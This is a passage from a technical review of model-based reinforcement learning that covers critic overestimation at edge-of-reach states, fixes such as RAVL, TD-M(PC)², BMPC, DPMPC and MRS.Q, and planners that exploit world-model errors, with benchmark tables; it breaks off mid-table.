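
The position at 10 cm is an ordinary recorded state. Moving the cube straight to the goal from there is worth 4.1. Pushing it out to 13 cm and back is worth only 1.4, but the critic's estimate is now 8.7, so the policy learns to push the cube away from the goal. A planner that looks three steps ahead makes the same mistake because it adds up the same rewards and the same value at 13 cm. Even an overestimate of 3.7 at 13 cm would be enough to cause this mistake.

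If the critic were a lookup table, the value at 13 cm would keep its initial value. In a neural network, raising the estimate at 12 cm may also raise the one at 13 cm, which raises the next target for 12 cm. Suppose, as a simplification, that each increase of 1 at 12 cm adds g at 13 cm. An error is then multiplied by γg in every round of updates. It shrinks if γg is below 1, but with γ = 0.99 and g = 1.05 it grows by about 4% per round, which multiplies it by more than 100 million over 500 rounds.

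### Training with a perfect world model

Researchers had mostly blamed the world model's errors for failures in this kind of training. Their methods therefore lower the predicted reward where learned dynamics models are uncertain, for instance because they disagree. If errors were the whole problem, a perfect model should make things better. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself and kept the rest of the training procedure. The penalties vanish in this case, so all of these methods turn into the same algorithm. The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE, the strongest of them at the time, and for RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose:

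| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Cheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
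| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Five of MOBILE's nine scores fell by more than 80%, although two of the three cheetah scores hardly changed. The replacement removes both the model's errors and the penalty, so the result shows that training can collapse without model errors, but not that those errors were harmless before.

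When Sims and colleagues trained with a learned model and no penalty, the critic's values grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. On the walker's medium-expert data, the predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards, and rewards of that size add up to about 400 at most. Inflated reward predictions therefore can't explain the growth. Wrongly predicted states could still contribute to it by leading to more states on which the critic has no training.

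To isolate the cause, Sims and colleagues built a toy world in which the agent moves a point around a plane, and the next position is exactly the current position plus the action. Rollouts start inside a small square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. Performance improved at first, but from about epoch 25 the policy began to steer toward positions outside its training data, and after epoch 160 it reached edge-of-reach positions. The critic's values then grew without limit. The final policy moved the point toward an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the reward.

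They then repeated the training with only one change, using the correct values at edge-of-reach states. These made up only 0.4% of the states, but the agent now learned the task. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because everything else about the training stayed the same. As in the earlier example with 1% of off-distribution plans, a small share of bad values was enough to ruin the result, because optimisation leads straight to them.

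### The minimum over several critics

Outside a toy world, nobody can fill in the correct values. RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains N critics and moves all of them towards a target that contains the lowest of their estimates:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ × min(Q¹(s′, π(s′)), …, Qᴺ(s′, π(s′))), for n = 1, …, N,

where π(s′) is the policy's action in the next state. Critics with different random starting weights tend to agree where training updates them and to disagree elsewhere. Taking the minimum therefore changes little at familiar states and lowers the estimate a lot at edge-of-reach states.

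With ten critics and independent normal errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose ten estimates for the cube at 13 cm average 15.7 with a standard deviation of 8. The lowest is then about 3.4, which is less than the true value of 5.7, so the policy gains nothing by pushing the cube there. If the estimates at 11 cm have a standard deviation of 0.2, taking the minimum lowers the estimate by only about 0.3. Taking the minimum doesn't help if all ten critics make the same mistake. The critics in the toy world didn't all make the same mistake, and RAVL did about as well as filling in the correct values.

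On D4RL, RAVL uses ten critics for every dataset except one, which needs 30, and adds a training term that keeps the critics diverse. Both ideas come from EDAC, an offline method without a world model. In EDAC, taking the minimum of the critics' values penalises actions unlike those in the recordings. RAVL trains its critics on actions from the current policy's rollouts, so the minimum mostly penalises states unlike those in the critics' training data. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the recorded behaviour.

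With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 over 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC. All of its lead over EDAC comes from the cheetah datasets. RAVL therefore performs about as well as the penalty methods with learned models, but it has a real advantage when the world model is perfect. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, since Sims and colleagues chose new settings of the diversity term for the perfect model, while the penalty methods had no penalty left to tune.

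They also argue that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because learned dynamics models tend to be uncertain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states are also likely to lie. On three datasets, the correlation between one such penalty and the spread of RAVL's critics was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. The two clearly overlap, but even the highest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variance, so the penalties could easily be correcting model errors as well.

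### Results with camera images

Sims and colleagues also added the minimum over five critics to an offline version of DreamerV2. These are the V-D4RL scores, where "mixed" is another name for medium-replay:

| Dataset | Walker, DreamerV2 | Walker, RAVL | Cheetah, DreamerV2 | Cheetah, RAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.7 | 29.7 | 31.7 | 36.9 |
| Mixed | 56.5 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| Medium | 34.1 | 48.6 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
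| Medium-expert | 43.9 | 47.6 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The overall average rose from 35.5 to 37.6. RAVL improved scores on the medium and medium-expert data, which probably cover fewer states, and lowered them on the mixed data. This is the expected pattern, because edge-of-reach states should matter most where coverage is poor. But most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Even for the largest difference, on the walker's medium data, the standard deviation over six runs was 19.7 for DreamerV2 and 8.7 for RAVL.

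These agents also kept a penalty for disagreement among learned dynamics models, because results were worse without it. Taking the minimum over critics has therefore not yet replaced this penalty in latent world models.

### Later tests and harder dynamics

Sims and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their findings. World models of the standard benchmarks are very accurate, so edge-of-reach effects dominate there. Elsewhere, model errors and edge-of-reach effects may occur together. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize RAVL as one of the methods whose heuristics suit standard benchmarks, where the recordings contain little variety.

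Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, put the role of short rollouts to a larger test. Their method trains without a penalty and continues each rollout until the disagreement among 100 learned models passes a threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, a rollout stops only when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. At 0.9, it stops at a level that a tenth of the recorded steps exceed. These are the average scores, including those on NeoRL, a benchmark with less varied recordings:

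| Tasks | Threshold 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL running robots | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| D4RL robot hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| D4RL ant mazes (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

Where scores collapsed, the critic's values were far above the returns the policies achieved. At the highest threshold, by contrast, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps on nearly all the long tasks. The value of the last state matters much less in rollouts that long. At γ = 0.99, its weight in a target that sums all the earlier rewards is 0.95 after five steps and 0.53 after 64.

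This fits the edge-of-reach explanation but also fits others, because short rollouts give more weight to every error in the last value, whether or not training ever updates that state. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) also points to bootstrapping as the source of the problem. An older offline form of Q-learning succeeded in only 3.8% of its training iterations, and replacing its bootstrapped targets with returns from model rollouts made it far more reliable.

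Longer rollouts give the world model more chances to make errors, a dilemma that *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also describes. Rollout length made much less difference in the ant mazes, where a four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal and its frequent contacts with the ground make its movements hard to predict. Over all six maze datasets, Ni and colleagues' method averaged 28.8, while the best pessimistic method with a world model averaged 64.9.

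## How planning during data collection leaves the critic wrong

An agent that gathers its own data can correct its critic by trying the actions the critic overrates, as the agent in control did in the Hopper experiment. But in TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the actions, while the critic estimates the return of the policy prior. When the critic overrates an action that the prior would take and the planner wouldn't, the agent rarely tries it, so the estimate stays too high.

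### A critic for a policy that seldom acts

For a recorded step, training moves the critic's estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, p(s′)),

where p(s′) is the action that the policy prior would take in the next state. The planner produced the recorded step, but it may do something quite different in s′.

Suppose the step brings the gripper to a point above the cube and earns no reward. The prior would now swing the arm sideways, an action worth 2 that the critic values at 9. With γ = 0.9, the target for the recorded step is 8.1 when it should be 1.8. The planner predicts where the swing leads and uses the critic only to value the state three steps later, so it may well reject the swing and close the gripper. Rejecting the swing is a good decision, but it leaves the critic's estimate of 9 uncorrected. Meanwhile, the prior learns to choose actions with high critic values, so it becomes even more likely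 to choose the swing.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a graph of six states, two of them terminal. The agent has the correct rewards and looks one step ahead, but its critic overestimates the value of the worse terminal state. From the left side of the graph, the agent always reaches the better terminal state and earns 10, so it never gets the experience that would correct the overestimate. From the right side, the overestimate leads it to the worse terminal state.

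Suppose the good end is worth 10 and the bad end 2, but the critic estimates them at 10 and 12. From the left, the step towards the bad end has a reward of −5. Ignoring discounting, the planner compares 10 with 12 − 5 = 7 and goes to the good end every time. From the right, both steps have a reward of 0, so the planner chooses the bad end and the agent gets 2. A greedy policy that followed the critic's values alone would have gone to the bad end on its first attempt from the left, and the result would have corrected the estimate.

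The planning agent also corrects the estimate once it has started on the right, so the example shows a delay, not a permanent error. Lin and colleagues argue that in practice the delay reinforces itself, because critic errors make the prior and the planner differ more, which leaves more of the prior's actions untested. They support this with an upper bound on the gap between the two policies' returns. With γ = 0.99 and three-step plans, the bound allows the gap to grow about 66-fold from one round of training to the next. But an upper bound doesn't show that such growth happens, so the evidence for it has to come from measurements.

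### How much lookahead helps

The worst-case bound given earlier for planning agents builds on a simpler one, which Lin and colleagues take from a method called LOOP:

loss ≤ [2 / (1 − γᴴ)] × [C + εₚ/2 + γᴴξ].

The loss is the best possible return minus the return of an agent that plans H steps ahead. The critic's largest error, measured against the values of the best possible policy, is ξ, and εₚ is how far the search falls short of the best plan. C is the contribution of the dynamics model:

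C = εₘ × [Rmax × (γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γᴴ⁻¹) + HγᴴVmax],

where εₘ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, Rmax the largest reward and Vmax the largest value. In words, a longer plan discounts the critic's error more heavily but gives the model more steps on which to go wrong.

Lin and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and H = 3, so the discount γᴴ is 0.97. A three-step plan's score therefore contains 97% of the critic's error at the last state, compared with 99% for a one-step plan. Most of the improvement in the bound comes from the factor in front, which falls from 200 to 67 because the loss recurs every three steps instead of every step.

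The model's term C grows with the length of the plan. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values can reach 100, C is 99εₘ for one step, 294εₘ for three and 947εₘ for ten. But the factor multiplying C shrinks in the same proportion, so the model contributes 19,800εₘ to the bound at every length. The bound therefore gives no reason to avoid long plans unless they make the search worse.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves the agent forward, the other nine lead to a dead end, and only the end of the chain gives a reward. The planner has a perfect model and a perfect critic. If it samples 1,000 random three-step plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one avoids the dead end. For ten-step plans, the chance is one in ten million. An agent that simply followed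 the critic would have no difficulty. TD-MPC2's policy prior makes its search less random than this, but the prior is itself learned from the critic's estimates.

### Measured errors in TD-MPC2

To measure the overestimation, Lin and colleagues ran TD-MPC2's policy prior without the planner for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted return with the critic's value estimates for the starting states. They chose these states because bootstrapping accumulates errors there. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) and from HumanoidBench, where the "H1hand" tasks use a humanoid robot with two dexterous hands.

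| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate of the prior's return |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| H1hand-Slide | 61 | 746% |
| H1hand-Run | 61 | 2,159% |

The errors were much larger on tasks with many motor commands, and they showed no sign of disappearing as training went on. Planning further ahead helped somewhat. On H1hand-Run, the error grew almost linearly over two million training steps with one-step plans, while with three-step plans it grew faster at first and then more slowly.

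### Keeping the prior near the planner

The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, TD-M(PC)², changes how the policy prior learns. For each recorded state, the agent also saves the planner's action distribution μ. Training then looks for a prior p that maximises the average of

Q(s, a) − α log p(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

over its own actions a. TD-MPC2 already has the first two terms, a high critic value and a small bonus for randomness. The new term penalises actions that the planner was unlikely to take. Say the planner's distribution for one motor is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A command of 0.8 then lowers log μ by 8 compared with a command of 0, while a command of 0.2 lowers it by only 0.5. With β = 1, the critic would have to rate the extreme command 8 points higher to make up for the penalty.

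The critic still estimates the value of the prior, but the prior now mostly takes actions for which the agent has data. Lin and colleagues constrain the prior rather than the planner because they expect that constraining the planner would hinder exploration. They also leave the penalty off early in training, until the critic's values have spread out, because the agent needs to explore freely in some tasks.

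The change adds fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. It brought the critic's values much closer to the measured returns on all four tasks. After two million steps, it achieved more than double TD-MPC2's average return on HumanoidBench. On seven difficult DMControl tasks, the gain was slight and came mainly from the simulated dog.

A prior trained only to imitate the planner did almost as well as one that also used the critic's values on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it. At least on those tasks, the critic therefore contributed little, and most of the benefit came from keeping the prior close to the planner.

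### A prior that imitates the planner

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a different reason for using imitation in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*. They noticed that TD-MPC2's prior performs far worse than its planner on hard tasks, so the planner scores the end of every plan with the value of a weak policy. Their method, BMPC, trains the prior to reproduce the planner's action distribution, and the improved prior then proposes better actions to the planner.

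The planner keeps changing, so the stored distributions go out of date. Replanning every training example would be far too slow, so BMPC replans 20 examples at every tenth update and writes the results back to the replay buffer. It replans 0.8% of the training examples, compared with 99% or more in earlier methods of this kind. This replanning adds 10–20% to the training time.

BMPC also trains its critic on targets that use an action from the current prior instead of an old action by the planner. The prior chooses this action at a recorded state, and the world model predicts the reward and the next state. Targets with more than one imagined step worked less well, probably because the world model's errors accumulate.

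On the seven hardest DMControl tasks, BMPC reached an average return of 795 after 90,000 steps, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000. An ablation on Dog Run and Humanoid Run helps explain why. When Wang and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 an additional prior, trained by imitation, that only proposed actions to the planner, performance did not improve. It improved when the critic also learned this prior's value, and again with the imagined targets, so the gain came from a better critic rather than better proposals.

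Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, ran both systems with and without their planners. These are some of the average returns over three training runs:

| Task | TD-MPC2, planner | TD-MPC2, prior alone | BMPC, planner | BMPC, prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Run | 358 | 89 | 678 | 670 |
| Dog Walk | 933 | 298 | 937 | 930 |
| Humanoid Run | 344 | 65 | 528 | 458 |
| H1hand-Run | 136 | 8 | 139 | 91 |
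| H1hand-Slide | 237 | 14 | 442 | 250 |
| H1hand-Stair | 100 | 24 | 403 | 208 |

Imitation nearly closes the gap between the prior and the planner for the dog and narrows it a lot for the humanoid with hands. But on the sliding and stair tasks, BMPC's prior still scores little more than half as much as its planner.

### Whose return the critic should match

With such different policies in one agent, the same critic can be too high and too low at once. *DPMPC* splits the error relative to the planner into two parts:

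critic's value − planner's return = (critic's value − prior's return) + (prior's return − planner's return).

The first bracket is the critic's error for the policy it is supposed to value, the prior. The second is the prior's return minus the planner's, which is usually negative. If the prior's return is 20, the planner's is 100 and the critic's estimate is 60, the critic overestimates the prior by 40 and underestimates the planner by 40.

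Much of the 2,159% overestimate on H1hand-Run seems to come from how badly the prior performs on its own. In the table above, the prior earns 8 and the planner 136. If discounting left that ratio unchanged, a critic that matched the planner's return exactly would overestimate the prior's by 1,600%. An overestimate of 2,159% would put the critic's value at about 181, only a third above the planner's return. This calculation is rough because it combines two sets of training runs and the planner's returns varied widely.

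Spieler and Behnke used the procedure of Lin and colleagues on Dog Run and found that TD-MPC2's critic overestimated returns early in training but underestimated them by the end. They take this as a sign that the mechanism is more complicated than steady overestimation.

They then let BMPC's much stronger policy control the dog and tested how well TD-MPC2's critics predicted its returns. A critic trained without a planner gave nearly every episode the same value, far below the true return. One trained with TD-MPC2's usual planner also underestimated the returns, but by less, and was quite accurate for the poorer episodes. So planning during data collection also helps, because it leads the agent to good states that the prior would never have reached.

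A critic that correctly values a weak policy can still lead to bad plans, because it underestimates what a stronger policy could achieve. In the example of the grasp and the push, the critic valued the end of the grasp at 6, so the grasp scored 5.18 and the push 4.90. If the policy prior usually drops the cube, a perfectly accurate critic might value that state at 1. The grasp would then score only 1.54, and the planner would choose the push even though it could have carried the cube to the goal.

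These measurements compare the critic's values with returns from states the agent reached, but the planner has to rank the imagined end states of competing plans. They therefore don't show directly how often a wrong value changes the planner's choice. Spieler and Behnke found that BMPC's returns on Dog Run tended to be lower when its value errors were larger (rank correlation −0.66 with the usual planner in control), but a fall by the dog could cause both.

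### A prior with several peaks

BMPC's prior is a Gaussian, with a single peak for each motor command. In one state of a pendulum task studied in *DPMPC*, pushing left or right with full force works equally well. Over 100 runs from that state, the planner's choices split 52 to 48 between the two, and it never chose a weaker push. A Gaussian fitted to those choices would be centred near zero, where the returns are lowest, and the critic would then learn the value of a policy that favours weak pushes.

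DPMPC replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion model, which can represent several separate peaks. The model starts from random noise and turns it into an action in 20 small steps. The agent stores the results of up to two planning runs for each recorded state, regularly refreshes some of them, and trains the diffusion model on actions drawn from them. The training gives more weight to actions that the critic rates as better than the prior's average.

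To check the critic, the experimenters took 50 states along the planner's path, restarted the simulator 50 times from each, and let the planner finish the episode. The figures below are average absolute errors as percentages of the planner's return, so they don't show whether the critic's estimates were too high or too low. BOOM, another 2025 successor to TD-MPC2, trains a Gaussian prior to make the planner's actions likely.

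| H1hand-Run | 0.4 million steps | 1.2 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC | 82.4 | 54.6 | 75.9 |
| BOOM | 69.3 | 59.0 | 29.4 |
| DPMPC | 51 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The differences were smaller on Dog Run, where final errors were about 1% for DPMPC, 5% for BMPC and 10% for BOOM. DPMPC's average return over seven H1hand tasks was 745, 12% above BOOM's, 57% above BMPC's and 131% above TD-MPC2's. Training DPMPC on H1hand-Run took 19.3 hours, compared with 15.6 for BMPC and 11.0 for TD-MPC2.

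Having several peaks can't be the whole explanation. The experimenters also tried a conditional variational autoencoder, a different kind of generative network, whose actions mostly formed two clusters. On H1hand-Run, its return stayed below 450, while the diffusion model reached about 750 within 0.7 million steps. The preference for better-rated actions also matters. Without it, the agent learned more slowly on Dog Run and ended with a lower return.

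### Lowering the critic's values instead

Chang and colleagues correct the critic and leave the prior unchanged. They started from MR.Q, an agent that learns a dynamics model only to obtain useful latent states and acts without a planner. When they added TD-MPC2's planner, MR.Q's returns fell on 16 of 17 tasks. TD-MPC2 itself earned higher returns with the planner than with its policy prior alone on 12 of the 17.

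The models' accuracy doesn't explain the difference. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the two dynamics models had similar errors, and MR.Q predicted the value of its plans much better, with an average error of 4 against 41 for TD-MPC2. Yet the planner lowered MR.Q's return by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

The critic did change. Chang and colleagues compared its values with the return of the acting policy, which here was the planner. Once the planner collected the data, MR.Q's critic overestimated that return on nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest on Ant, the only task where planning helped. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated less overall, but its errors were large on the tasks where its prior did better without planning. A critic can therefore overestimate the return of the planner that collects the data, as well as that of the prior.

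Using the planner's own actions in the training targets would remove the mismatch, but it would require planning for each of the 256 examples in every batch. Chang and colleagues doubt that imitating the planner is a good substitute. They found that the planner's choice in a given state changes much more during training than the policy network's, so a prior trained this way has to follow an unstable target.

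MRS.Q trains ten critics and uses the lowest of their values, much as RAVL does offline. It uses this minimum both in the training targets and as the last value in every plan. The prior may still differ from the planner, but the prior's untested actions now tend to get low values. When the planner used the average of the ten critics instead, scores fell by 0.33 on Gym, a set of simulated running robots, and by 0.19 on the humanoid with hands.

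The comparison below covers one million steps and ten training runs per task. Gym scores are relative to TD3, an older algorithm, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000.

| Method | Gym | DMControl | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planner | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
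| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

TD-M(PC)² again doubles TD-MPC2's score on the humanoid with hands, but both it and BMPC do worse than TD-MPC2 on the humanoid without hands. Keeping the prior near the planner evidently does not improve results on every task. BMPC has the best score on DMControl, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitating the planner fails because its choices are unstable.

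MRS.Q scores highest in the other three columns, though part of its lead comes from MR.Q. On Gym, MR.Q scored 1.46 without a planner, so search with ten critics added only 0.08, and on DMControl it lowered the score by 0.03. Using the minimum over ten critics in TD-MPC2 raised its scores by only 0.02 to 0.11. Planning with a corrected critic helped most on the humanoid with hands, raising the score from 0.31 to 0.58. DPMPC also reports its largest gains there, but its experiments don't include MRS.Q, so they don't show whether a closer prior or a more pessimistic critic works better on that task.

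## Plans that succeed only in the model's prediction

A planner with a perfect critic could still choose bad plans. For example, the gripper may close beside the cube while the world model predicts a held cube, as in the missed grasps that Sommer and Schilling found. The critic correctly gives the predicted latent state a high value, but the planned actions don't lead there. Search favours such plans, as it favours overrated states, because the error raises their scores.

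### A controller that put out imagined fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game. In the game, monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy and used them to train the model to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller to maximize survival time in the model.

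In early runs, the controller found movements that kept the imagined monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. No such movements exist in the real game. The world model draws each next state from a probability distribution, so Ha and Schmidhuber could make the imagined game more random by raising a setting called the temperature:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
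|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Agents trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better in the real game than a random policy, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never shot, no matter what the agent did, so the agent could survive without finding a trick to exploit the model's errors. Such tricks are harder to find at higher temperatures because they have to work despite random variation, but too much randomness makes the imagined game too hard to learn from.

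### Longer searches and worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found a similar effect in planners that run a new search for every problem. They took released world models, ran CEM for its usual 30 iterations, and executed its current plan after each iteration, always from the same starting state. They looked most closely at Wall, where DINO-WM guides an agent through a door in a wall, and at TwoRoom and the cube task, both with LeWorldModel. These models predict one latent state for each block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks.

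None of these planners has a trained critic. They score a plan by its latent distance to the goal image, so lower scores are better. Tian and colleagues compare the predicted distance with the true distance, which is measured from the image the simulator produces at the end of the plan. Any gap comes from the world model. The experiments therefore don't measure a critic's overestimation, but a critic that rated the same predicted states would be affected by the same errors.

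On Wall, CEM solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Success fell less on the cube task, from 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom, from 80% to 77%. Boney and colleagues described a similar case in 2019, with a model that predicts state variables instead of latent states.

Tian and colleagues use the word "adversarial" for a plan that ends at the goal in the model's prediction but misses it when the agent carries it out. A planner's adversarial rate is

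problems that some iteration solved but the final plan fails / problems that some iteration solved.

For CEM on Wall, this rate is 64/122, or 52%. Of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner measured, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include both CEM and MPPI and all three families of world models in the study. The third family, JEPA-WM, predicts in the feature space of a frozen encoder, as DINO-WM does.

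The rate somewhat exaggerates the damage, because it counts a success in any of 30 attempts. On the cube task it counts 25 problems as lost, but the final plans solved only about 8 fewer of the 200 problems than the plans from the best single iteration. On some of the 25, an earlier plan may have ended just inside the tolerance for success and a later one just outside it. But Tian and colleagues could compare the successful and failing plans on 61 Wall problems and 21 cube problems, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time, which chance alone would not explain.

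### Wrong position labels in the Wall data

The failures on Wall come from an unusual mismatch in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The world model learns from both and predicts that an action changes the position by half as much as it really does. Its validation loss looks normal, but CEM exploited the error by choosing actions that were too large.

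Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, which raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 82% and lowered its adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. On a set of 50 problems, fine-tuning on the corrected labels reached 84% success, while the same fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 42%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The study's best-known number therefore comes largely from faulty data. Tian and colleagues report no such fault in the other tasks, where adversarial rates range from 0% to 47%.

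### Why novelty scores miss these plans

One possible defence is to reject plans whose predicted states look unlike the training data. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, built such a defence into DINO-WM. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on latent states from the world model's training images. It should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they added the reconstruction error of every predicted state to the cost:

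cost = distance to the goal + w × (sum of the reconstruction errors).

They tested this with deliberately small training sets, in simulations where a robot arm moves loose grains, a rope or a cloth. With the best weight w for each task, the final distance to the goal shape fell from 0.391 to 0.362 for the grains, from 1.394 to 1.014 for the rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 for the cloth. Each distance is an average over only five scenes, and the weight matters a lot. Increasing it from 0.25 to 0.375 raised the cloth distance back to 8.246.

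Tian and colleagues tested whether scores of this kind can tell adversarial plans from successful ones. They took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and measured how often a score rates a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one. This frequency would be 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for random guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
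| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The novelty scores fail because the predicted end state is ordinary. The planner searches for a rollout that ends near the goal image, and a cube resting at its target is common in the training data. The predicted end state is as close to the training data as a real image is for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and 95% of those on the cube task. The edge-of-reach states described earlier differ because the critic had never trained on them. Several critics would probably assign similar values to a cube at its target, so taking their minimum would not help either.

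A novelty penalty might still help if the planner applies it during the search. Jing and Boularias applied theirs to every candidate at every step, whereas Tian and colleagues scored finished plans from a search without a penalty. Even a weak signal can improve the ranking of candidates if the planner uses it from the start.

Restricting the actions also gives mixed results. When Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range of the training data, success rose to 52% on Wall but fell to 61% on the cube task and 70% on TwoRoom. Only 3% of the actions on the cube task had been outside that range, and the failures there come from unusual combinations of ordinary actions.

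*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same risk and proposes two safeguards. The first decodes a numerical description of the final configuration from the predicted state and compares it with the goal. The second moves the finished plan's actions back into the allowed range. But the decoder uses the same predicted state as the latent distance, so comparing its output with the goal can't verify that the planned actions would produce that state.

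### The round-trip check

A plan, unlike a finished image, includes the actions that should produce the result. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) use these actions to test a rollout. They train an inverse-dynamics network to infer the action between two successive states. If the inferred action differs from the planned one, the planner adds a penalty to the cost. They report better planning across four world models and six tasks.

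Tian and colleagues adapt this idea to models that predict one state per block of five actions. Suppose the arm moves sideways by 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 cm in one block and by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 cm in another. Both blocks move it 10 cm, so a network that receives only the first and last states can't distinguish them. It may predict 2 cm for every action, which gives the second block a squared error of 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10 even though that plan is sound. The actions sum to 10 cm in both blocks, so the network can infer the sum. On TwoRoom, a network trained to infer the sums explained 96% of their variance, while one trained to infer single actions did no better than always predicting the average.

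The round-trip check therefore compares sums. For a plan a with H blocks, the mismatch is

r(a) = (1/H) × Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

where Σ runs over the blocks, ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁ are the predicted states before and after block t, g is the inverse-dynamics network, and s(aₜ) is the sum of the planned actions. If the planned movements add up to 20 cm but the predicted states look 10 cm apart, that block contributes 100. The planner then minimises

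predicted cost + β × [σ(predicted cost) / σ(r)] × r(a),

where σ is the standard deviation over the candidates of the current iteration. The ratio puts both terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the check.

The penalty only has to rank a working plan above an adversarial one. Suppose the working plan has a predicted cost of 0.3, the adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.1, and the mismatch r has a combined weight of 0.05. The planner then chooses the working plan if its mismatch is more than 4 below the adversarial plan's.

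The inverse-dynamics network trains in minutes on the world model's own data, leaves the world model unchanged, and adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time. These are the success rates of a single search, in per cent, for all thirteen combinations:

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68 | 24 | 55 |
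| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52 | 39 | 76 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47 | 37 | 41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32 | 56 | 94 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17 | 62 | 72 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16 | 64 | 79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14 | 71 | 75 |
| LeWorldModel, PushT | CEM | 8 | 82 | 81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | CEM | 7 | 77 | 81 |
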